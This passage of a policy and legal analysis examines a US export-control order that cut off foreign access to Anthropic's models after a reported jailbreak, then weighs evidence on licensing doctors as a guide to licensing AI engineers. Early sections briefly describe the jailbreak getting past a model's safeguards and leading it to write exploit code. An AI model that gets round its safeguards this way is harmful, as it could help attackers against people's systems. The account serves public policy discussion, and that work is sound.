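The government's account begins with a warning from another company, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. According to David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks thought the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. An official gave a similar account on the day, and added that the models should stay locked until the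 government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*).

Anthropic considered the fault minor. It wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws. It did not mention an earlier request to withdraw the model. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

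After studying Amazon's report, Anthropic added that Fable had found several weaknesses in software and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. The company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded.

If that comparison was fair, attackers who lost access to Fable could get the same capabilities elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, using only the examples in one report. Officials had to decide quickly whether the same technique would unlock more dangerous abilities, which would have been hard to rule out by Friday evening.

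The government's later explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and not from a phone call. He named CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, as the office that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Perhaps CAISI was worried about what the model could do without its safeguards, or perhaps one side has described CAISI's view imprecisely. Outsiders can't tell because the government has not published the evaluation.

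The repair took a little over two weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. The government can fairly say that its pressure produced a tighter safeguard, whether or not the old one was dangerously weak.

### A fault in a model, a ban on people

Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. He feared that military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor also reported American concern that a Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, had close links to China.

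These problems need different remedies. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows the wording, so all users need a better filter. Anthropic can drop a partner it can't trust. A ban on foreigners addresses neither problem well. If Anthropic had been able to apply it exactly, an American criminal would have kept his access to Fable while a hospital in Lisbon lost it. A foreign spy could also have opened an account in an American's name.

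The order was meant to stop a dangerous capability but restricted people by nationality, probably because export law was the only power officials had. Export law lets the Commerce Department control what goes abroad or to foreigners, but Congress has given the department no general power to take an unsafe model off the American market.

The order also shut out some of the people best placed to help. Rozenshtein pointed out that it could bar Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model they needed to examine and fix. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, was now a foreign user too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued, in EFF's summary, that defenders need the best models to find and repair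 flaws before attackers with slightly weaker models exploit them. Anthropic still finished the repair fairly quickly, so losing its foreign staff was not crippling. The repair might have gone worse if the fault had been harder to fix or the laboratory had employed fewer American researchers.

### Is a model "technology"?

Lutnick claimed two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second comes from the department's regulations, which let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries.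 Mayer Brown thinks public evidence of the models' hacking abilities supports the fear of such a risk, but it knows of no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person.

Both powers apply only to things that export law covers, such as goods, software and "technology". The statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of another item. Blueprints for a missile engine fit this definition because the engine is the other item. Lutnick did not name the items for which Fable and Mythos were necessary. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, long before anyone had such AI models in mind.

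The Biden administration's narrower AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, put certain model weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, so by June 2026 the department had no working rule on weights to apply to Anthropic.

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have wanted to control.

| What the rule controls | Whom it stops | Main difficulty |
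|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack | Foreign users who would obtain them | Lutnick's letter named no such answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce has treated remote use as outside export law |

The law applies most clearly to a model's weights, since they are the technology itself. It may also apply to dangerous answers. If Fable wrote a working program for breaking into a power network, that program could count as information necessary for using controlled cyber tools. But the June order went further than a control on such answers would, because it barred foreign students from using the model at all, even for help with an essay.

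### Is access an export?

A foreign customer who uses Fable sends a question to a computer in an American data centre and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay in the data centre. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to describe as an export. Inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. The department explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also treated remote use of software as outside its controls if the customer received no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since.

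The government's best reply is that access to a model does transfer some of the technology, though slowly, because a rival can copy the model's abilities from its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this with a lot of work, but the deemed-export rule still expressly exempts that version. By analogy, the essay argues, the possibility of laborious copying shouldn't turn access to a model into an export.

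This is a good argument about the current rules but a less convincing one about what they should be. Distillation costs much less than training a frontier model from scratch, and it gives a rival much of the benefit of stolen weights. The department could write a rule that reflects this, but it would have to withdraw or limit its earlier opinions and explain where it draws the line between a laboratory sending millions of questions and a student sending ten.

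Anthropic might also claim the exemption for software that is already available to the public. But the public had been able to use Fable, not to obtain a copy, and Anthropic couldn't easily argue both that its users receive no technology and that it has published the technology to them.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote use of items that export law already covers, which would settle much of this in the government's favour. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove a doubt.

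The bill would not settle whether a model is such an item, so the department would still need to identify the controlled technology, ideally in a published rule. If it did, the power would be very broad, because nearly every customer of a closed model uses it remotely. A decision in Washington could cut a country's hospitals or banks off from their AI systems. Sobhan reports that some European legislators already call this a "kill switch" and cite it as a reason to build their own models.

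### Was the process fair?

The great advantage of an is-informed letter is speed. If a public model could help strangers attack power stations, no sensible government would spend months collecting comments on a draft rule. The objection is that the department had to do so little before or after it sent the letter. Lutnick gave Anthropic no details of the fault, no deadline for a decision and no criteria for lifting the restriction. In his second letter he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

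On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether he had tested them against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether he had followed the part of the 2018 Act that requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology.

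In July, Kessler partly answered that last question, telling the House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter and none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but not is-informed letters. That answer may be enough for the power over military-intelligence risks, but it is weaker for the power over emerging technologies, where a statute provides for consultation. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that bind everyone equally.

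The Constitution may require more than the export regulations do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that due process normally requires notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before the government takes away someone's property or licence. Courts weigh the person's loss, the risk of a mistake and the burden a fuller procedure would place on the government. If the public is in imminent danger, the hearing can come afterwards.

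The closest precedent is probably *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to reply. Anthropic could make a similar claim about a product it had already launched, although a temporary restriction on exports takes away less than a forced sale.

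Few companies are likely to test such a claim in court. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A developer that depends on officials' goodwill for its next release will usually prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

Mayer Brown suggests a better way to follow up a letter. The department has a holding category for newly important items that are not yet on the main control list. It could use that category to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer could check its own models. A letter could then cover the first few days of an emergency, until a published standard replaced it. The Nvidia letter of 2022 led to a public rule within weeks, whereas Lutnick's letter led to a private agreement.

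### Equal treatment

The order treated one company differently from its rivals, and foreigners differently from Americans. Mark and Scher discuss the first difference using *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). An Illinois village demanded a strip of land 33 feet wide from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, but asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court held that she could sue if the village had no rational reason for treating her differently.

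Anthropic could point out that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. It could also cite Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, who celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. But the government needs only a rational reason, and it would have one if Anthropic did refuse to fix a known fault. Mark and Scher think such claims by AI developers will rarely succeed.

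A court has since ruled for Anthropic in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February and March 2026 the government declared it a risk to the military's supply chain and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In late August Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's designation and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record supporting the government's actions "slim". The ruling did not cover the export letter, which came from another department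 under another law, but it would give a judge in a later case a reason to ask whether the stated concern was the real one.

The federal government can defend rules based on nationality more easily than states can. Since *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Supreme Court has been strict with states that treat resident foreigners worse than citizens. It is much more lenient with the federal government, which is responsible for immigration and foreign affairs. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), it let Congress deny some resident foreigners a form of public health insurance. A federal court might well uphold the June order, but California could not easily copy it.

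On the same day as *Mathews*, however, the court struck down a rule that kept most foreigners out of the federal civil service, in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*. The agency that managed government jobs had defended the rule with arguments about foreign policy, which was not its responsibility. The Commerce Department is in a stronger position because controlling exports is its job. But Lutnick feared only a few governments and restricted the citizens of nearly every country. A ban on citizens of China and Russia alone would have matched his reason better, but it would have put the whole burden on a group of researchers who already feel under suspicion.

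### Are weights speech?

If a model counts as speech, the government needs a much stronger justification for restricting it. The rulings in favour of Bernstein and Junger protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that this reasoning does not extend to weights, which are instructions to a machine. He also argued that conveying information about the model does not make weights speech, citing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Kerr observed that handing over a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, robbing a bank would be speech about how to rob banks.

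Mark and Scher similarly expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights that training produces. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also regard sharing weights as conduct, though they accept that people may have a right to receive a model's answers.

The opposing case begins with that right. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that the post office could not require a man to return a card before it delivered communist propaganda from China. The paper argues that a model's answers are information too, whoever or whatever wrote them. It adds that a developer makes editorial choices, much as a newspaper does, when it selects training data and decides what the model will refuse. EFF argues more broadly that free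 expression requires access to tools such as language models, and that export controls on them are especially open to abuse.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because one is mostly discussing a model's weights and the other is mostly discussing its answers. Rozenshtein allows that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it prevented them from using a model, just as the government could not ban a video game on the grounds that nobody reads its code. The June order left the weights on Anthropic's servers and restricted their use, so it is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a ban on publishing weights would be.

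The government would answer that it restricted only foreigners, and that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans lost Fable because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. Barthold's paper suggests a reply based on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a city punish a bookseller for an obscene book whose contents he might not have known. A bookseller facing that risk would stock fewer books, which would burden his customers. An order that a company can obey only by cutting off Americans burdens them in the same way.

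Even a court that accepted all this might allow a licensing system for models. Mark and Scher say that if such a system restricts speech, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation without proving that an attack was near. Judges may be similarly cautious about models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

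Lutnick's letter would do badly on those four safeguards. It set no standard and no deadline, and it left Anthropic to apply for permission. Judge Fletcher had found much the same faults in the encryption rules. A statute without those faults could restrict the same model for the same reason and have a much better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

### From an order to a request

In late June, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the next major release. This was the first time the government had made such a request before an American model came out, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI began on 26 June with around 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve. In OpenAI's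 own tests, the model was below the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. The general release followed on 9 July, according to the website Automated Home.

OpenAI complied but objected. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the public and from people who defend computer networks. The arrangement was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose two products overnight. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the process in executive order 14409. That order creates no mandatory licensing, but a company will find it hard to refuse a request from officials who can impose a licence requirement by letter.

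Anthropic is drafting part of the missing standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their scale would rate the severity of a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is right, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. The scale would be useful because it would give both sides something specific to argue about. However, companies that sell models have an interest in a lenient scale, so the government would need to set the level at which it acts.

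By September the restrictions on Anthropic's most capable models no longer depended on nationality. Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees a wider shift from controlling objects, such as chips and weights, to controlling who may use a capability and for what purpose. He warns that this makes gatekeepers of private companies, which have commercial reasons to let customers in. Vetting is still a better way to decide who gets access than nationality, because it can admit a British hospital's security team and exclude an American with no good reason to use Mythos.

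The courts may never rule on the June order. Legion, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June after losing Fable, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Karn's encryption case ended for that reason. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the no-fly list after the government took him off it, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back on it. Lutnick's express right to reimpose the controls would help Legion make the same argument.

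China restricts exports of AI technology through a published list, whereas Lutnick used a private letter. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added several AI technologies, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendation, to its list of technologies that require an export licence. The timing suggests that officials had TikTok in mind, since the app depends on its recommendations. But the list applied to every company in China, and a developer could look up whether it covered a technology, which Anthropic could not do in June.

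## Does licensing practitioners protect the public? Evidence from medicine

A government that wants a better test than nationality can judge people by what they know and how they work. American states have licensed doctors on this basis for well over a century. Researchers have studied whether licensing makes patients safer by comparing places with and without it, and places with strict and loose rules.

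### Getting a licence and keeping it

Each state licenses its own doctors. A candidate usually completes four years of medical school, passes the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and works under supervision in a hospital for at least a year. The state's medical board, most of whose members are doctors, then grants a licence that covers all of medicine. A psychiatrist could legally remove an appendix, but no hospital would allow it, because hospitals decide which procedures each of their doctors may perform. Private bodies certify specialists.

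Boards also discipline doctors. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) explains that boards in the United States and Canada follow much the same steps. They investigate every written complaint, dismiss the frivolous ones and try to settle minor ones informally. Most of the others end in a warning or more training. For the most serious complaints, and for all complaints of sexual misconduct, a board holds a hearing similar to a trial and can take away the doctor's licence.

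The states' power to license doctors rests on the case of Frank Dent, who practised in West Virginia. In 1882 the state made it a crime to practise medicine without a certificate from its board of health. A doctor could get one by graduating from a reputable medical college, passing an exam, or having practised in the state for the ten years before March 1881. Dent had practised for only about five, and the board rejected his diploma. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). It held that a state could make its requirements as difficult as it liked if they were appropriate to the profession and people could meet them by reasonable study. The historian James Mohr argues in the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr* that the ruling rested on disingenuous premises and let the state create a new profession by law.

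A licensing law for AI engineers would probably satisfy *Dent*. But legislators would have to decide what to do about people already in the field. West Virginia's exemption for doctors with ten years' experience would be of little use as a model, because Google researchers introduced transformers in 2017 and nobody has yet been building them for that long.

### The drug and the doctor

American governments regulate both medical technology and the people who use it. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and many medical devices, while the states license the doctors who prescribe them. Two disasters help explain why neither kind of rule is enough by itself to protect the public.

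In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a useful antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Licensed doctors had prescribed it in good faith, and they could not have known from their training that the company hadn't tested whether it was safe. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

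The second case involved two drugs that the FDA had approved separately but never in combination. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others, a practice known as off-label prescribing. In the 1990s doctors gave millions of patients fenfluramine and phentermine together for weight loss. In 1997 doctors at the Mayo Clinic reported damaged heart valves in 24 women who had taken both, and the manufacturer withdrew fenfluramine that year. A regulator who tests AI models one at a time could miss a dangerous combination in the same way.

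David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for widely used drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. But off-label prescribing also lets doctors treat children and people with rare diseases, for whom companies seldom run trials. The states trust a doctor's judgement here because they have checked her training and can punish her if she is reckless.

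For a few drugs, the FDA regulates prescribers as well as the drug itself. Isotretinoin, an acne medicine, can cause severe birth defects, so doctors and pharmacies must enrol in a programme before they can prescribe or dispense it. Anthropic similarly restricts Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, though the company, rather than a regulator, chooses who qualifies.

### Midwives before the Second World War

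Some of the clearest evidence that licensing saves lives comes from the licensing of midwives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson, Brown and colleagues studied the period from 1900 to 1940, when many states began to require midwives to be licensed. Most women then gave birth at home, attended by one doctor or midwife. Puerperal fever, an infection that attendants often carried on their hands, caused nearly half of the deaths in childbirth.

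The rules varied widely between states. California required a diploma from a recognised school and a pass in a state exam. Mississippi officials judged an applicant by her character, cleanliness and intelligence, and by whether she had a reputation for calling a doctor when a birth went wrong.

Anderson and colleagues compared the change in maternal deaths in states that began licensing midwives with the change over the same years in states that did not. They adjusted for differences in population, rules for doctors, and water and milk quality. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, or about 50 deaths per 100,000 births, compared with an average of 648 in their data. Midwives attended only about 40 per cent of births before the First World War, so if the whole improvement was among their clients, those women's death rate fell by about 18 per cent.

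Deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall in states with licensing, which suggests that the drop in maternal deaths was not due to those states becoming cleaner in other ways. The researchers also checked whether attendants had started to record maternal deaths under other causes, such as kidney disease, and found no sign of it. The drop was larger in cities, where officials seem to have enforced the law more strictly, and in states that required a diploma.

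These results are persuasive but imprecise, since the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 3 to 12 per cent. The study also can't fully separate the effect of the licence from that of the training that came with it, because public health nurses in some states taught midwives the basics before certifying them. This matters for AI policy because a government could pay for training without forbidding anyone to work.

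Doctors had campaigned for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers were more likely to die when a doctor attended the birth than when a trained midwife did. Doctors came to births after treating patients with infectious diseases, and they used forceps too readily. By 1900 most states required doctors to be licensed, so licensing did not guarantee safe practice even among the better-educated group.

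Kiser (2024) used birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study American states that began to license midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent because the licences gave women more choice of attendant, but Kiser found little evidence that licensing affected the health of mothers or babies.

### Stricter rules and higher prices

Because every state already licenses its doctors and dentists, modern researchers usually have to compare strict rules with looser ones rather than licensing with no licensing. The results are much less favourable.

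Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, compared the teeth of young Air Force recruits who had grown up under different states' rules for dentists. An earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), counted a state as heavily regulated if it passed fewer than 80 per cent of exam candidates and made it hard for dentists from other states to practise there. Recruits from those states had no better teeth than other recruits. But moving from the loosest rules to the strictest raised dental prices by 14 to 16 per cent, and dentists' incomes were 10 per cent higher.

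All these recruits had grown up in states that licensed dentists, so the study doesn't show what would happen if anyone could practice dentistry. A young person's teeth also depend on diet and brushing, which could hide a modest difference in the quality of dentists.

Nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, do some of the same work as doctors. Some states let them practise independently, while others require them to work under a doctor or limit what they can prescribe. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Kleiner, Marier and colleagues found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 per cent, but found no evidence that they affected quality or safety. Infant deaths, one of the measures used, are a weak test because a routine check-up rarely determines whether a baby lives.

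Bhai and Mitchell (2024), in *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health*, used a more sensitive measure, parents' ratings of their children's health. These ratings rose after a state let nurse practitioners work independently. Some parents may have given higher ratings because they were pleased to get an appointment, but the study still offers little evidence that the stricter rules protected anyone.

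The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) cites a Mercatus Center review of 19 studies of licensing in various occupations. Three found that licensing improved results for consumers, four found that it made them worse, and 12 were mixed or unclear. Both research centres favour free markets, but the review's count fits the medical studies fairly well.

These findings plausibly mean that the first basic requirements do most of the good, while later, stricter ones mostly raise prices. Nobody licenses AI engineers now, so the evidence on midwives is a better guide than the evidence on dentists to what a first law might achieve. The evidence on dentists is a warning about how the profession might use the law afterwards.

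### What can an exam predict?

Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec who had taken Canada's clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996. In the exam, doctors graded how candidates interviewed and examined people trained to act as patients. By 2005 the medical authorities had upheld 696 complaints against the group, about 3 for every 100 doctors a year.

Doctors who communicated poorly in the exam later received more complaints. A score two standard deviations lower, about the gap between an average candidate and one near the bottom, was associated with 1.17 more upheld complaints per 100 doctors a year. The effect is real, but the score would be a poor basis for refusing anyone a licence because its reliability was only 0.25 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means pure chance and 1 means perfect consistency. A slightly different set of acted cases could easily have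 changed who came last.

The study also can't show what the exam achieved by keeping people out, because it covered only doctors who obtained licences. Only 230 of them had failed at the first attempt, and most of those passed later. Both countries abolished their acted-patient exams in 2021, after the United States had suspended its version during the pandemic.

Newer studies look at deaths instead of complaints. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors' scores in the specialist exam for internal medicine with their patients' outcomes across about half a million hospital stays. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were about 8 per cent less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors who scored in the bottom quarter.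 Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training did not predict patient outcomes, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024).

The American Board of Internal Medicine owns the exam, and some of the researchers work for the board (Medical Xpress, 2024). They compared doctors in the same hospital, which removes one likely source of error. But the exam certifies specialists, and doctors can legally practise without passing it.

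The evidence for the licensing exam itself is weaker. According to USMLE, a study of nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania linked higher scores with fewer deaths and shorter stays. The exam's owner also employed the researchers on this study, and The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) spends almost 45 minutes on criticisms of it.

The supervisors' ratings are a warning to AI companies that a manager's good opinion of an engineer may be a poor measure of how safe her work is.

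### The doctors with several claims

Medical boards might do more good by dealing with a few bad doctors than by raising the entry standard for all. In a 2016 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, David Studdert and colleagues examined 66,426 malpractice payments made for American doctors between 2005 and 2014 and found that about 1 per cent of doctors accounted for 32 per cent of the payments.

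That figure exaggerates the problem a little. Only about 6 per cent of doctors had any payments in those ten years, so a small group was bound to account for most of them. Still, about 1 per cent of doctors had two or more, four times as many as would be expected if payments had fallen on doctors at random. A doctor with three payments was also about three times as likely to have another as a doctor with one. Specialty explains part of this, since neurosurgeons face far more claims than psychiatrists, but a difference remained when the researchers allowed for it.

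Boards often take no action against such doctors. In a later study, Studdert's team found that more than 90 per cent of doctors with at least five payments were still practising. The chance of discipline also depends on where a doctor works. John Harris and Elena Byhoff found that between 2010 and 2014 the strictest state boards took about eight actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, and the most lenient about two. Doctors in one state are unlikely to be four times as bad as those in another, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the boards' budgets, laws and attitudes.

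Boards also depend on others to report problems. Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon with a Texas licence, injured more than 30 patients around Dallas between 2011 and 2013, and two of them died. His first hospital let him resign and did not report him to the national database that Congress had created to stop dangerous doctors from moving on unnoticed. Other surgeons complained to the Texas board in 2012, but it did not suspend him until June 2013. A jury convicted him in 2017 of injuring an elderly patient, and he received a life sentence.

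A board for AI engineers would have the same trouble, and probably more of it. It would depend on companies to report misconduct in their own laboratories. Those reports could embarrass the companies and reveal their secrets, so the law would need to require them.

### A guild with legal powers

Economists have long suspected that licensing mainly serves the people who hold licences. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets argued in 1945 that limiting entry to a profession reduces the supply of its services and raises the price. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman called the American Medical Association perhaps the strongest trade union in the country. He proposed letting anyone practise medicine and relying on private certificates, reputation and lawsuits to protect patients.

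There is good evidence that licensing reduces the supply of practitioners. Research presented to the Wisconsin Legislature compared neighbouring areas on either side of state borders and found 17 to 27 per cent fewer people working in an occupation on the side that licensed it. The Cato Institute, which opposes most licensing, says that any gain in quality must therefore be large enough to outweigh the higher prices. That is a fair test, because a patient who can't afford a licensed dentist may end up with no dentist at all.

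Licensing has also excluded people unfairly. After the educator Abraham Flexner published a report on medical schools for the Carnegie Foundation in 1910, state boards increasingly refused to license graduates of schools that fell short of the new standards. Seven schools trained Black doctors at the time. Flexner thought only Howard and Meharry deserved support, and the other five had closed by 1923. These closures were especially serious because most other medical schools accepted few or no Black students. Kendall Campbell and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the five schools could have trained as many as 35,000 more doctors by 2019 if they had survived and grown, which is uncertain because several were already short of money.

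The midwives who lost work to doctors were also mostly Black or foreign-born, and Anderson and colleagues note that the midwives lacked the political influence to resist.

In a more recent example, dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. When beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them to stop. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises its decisions.

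Defenders of licensing reply that patients can't judge a doctor as they would a restaurant, and that a patient who chooses badly may not get another chance. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that patients' uncertainty about the quality of care makes medicine unlike most markets. Excluding the worst practitioners can also increase demand, because people are more willing to use a service they trust. On this view, the abuses in North Carolina and elsewhere are reasons to put more outsiders on the boards and to remove requirements that don't improve safety.

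Defenders of licensing have an even better argument in the case of AI, and part of it comes from Friedman. He accepted that licensing has a stronger justification when bad work harms people who never chose the practitioner, such as when an incompetent doctor starts an epidemic, but he thought this was seldom the real problem in medicine. With AI, a model that helps somebody make a pathogen could harm people who never chose its developer. Certifying careful developers would not protect those people, because a certificate only helps customers choose.

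The danger of a guild would still be serious. The country has only five to ten frontier developers, so most people qualified to write an AI exam would work for one of them or own its shares. They could easily agree on requirements that those developers' staff already met and a start-up's staff did not.

### Can a board control what professionals say?

Many professionals do much of their work by talking, so rules on their work can become rules on speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law on centres that try to dissuade pregnant women from having abortions. Licensed centres had to display a notice that the state offered free or cheap abortions. By five votes to four, the court held that the law was probably unconstitutional and refused to give "professional speech" less protection than other speech, with two exceptions. States can require professionals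 to disclose plain facts about their services, and can regulate conduct that happens to involve speech, for example by requiring a patient's informed consent before surgery.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state law against "conversion therapy", which tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. She only talked with her clients and used no drugs or physical methods. The state argued that it was regulating a treatment, but eight of the nine justices disagreed. They held that the law favoured one point of view, because it let Chiles support a client's identity but not help the client try to change it, and that lower courts should have examined it much more strictly.

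Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for a profession, not the opinions of its members. He also distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that bad advice caused an injury. He added that experts can be wrong, and that not long ago many considered homosexuality a mental disorder. A law of that time could have forbidden counsellors to tell gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

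Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the result but thought a law that regulated professionals' speech on a subject without favoring one side would be a harder case. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. She saw the law as an ordinary limit on medical treatment, since Chiles could still praise conversion therapy in public and was barred only from providing it to minors.

Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect other laws on medical practice. Applied to AI engineers, the ruling would probably let a state require an engineer to pass a security exam before working on a frontier model, but not take away her licence for arguing that the dangers of AI were exaggerated. A ban on publishing instructions for removing a model's safeguards would probably fall between the two, in the category that Kagan left open.

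NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, thinks *Chiles* also threatens state bills that dictate what AI systems may say. That is less certain, because Chiles was a person expressing her own views, and courts have not settled whether a model's answers deserve the same protection.

### Would a licence work for AI engineers?

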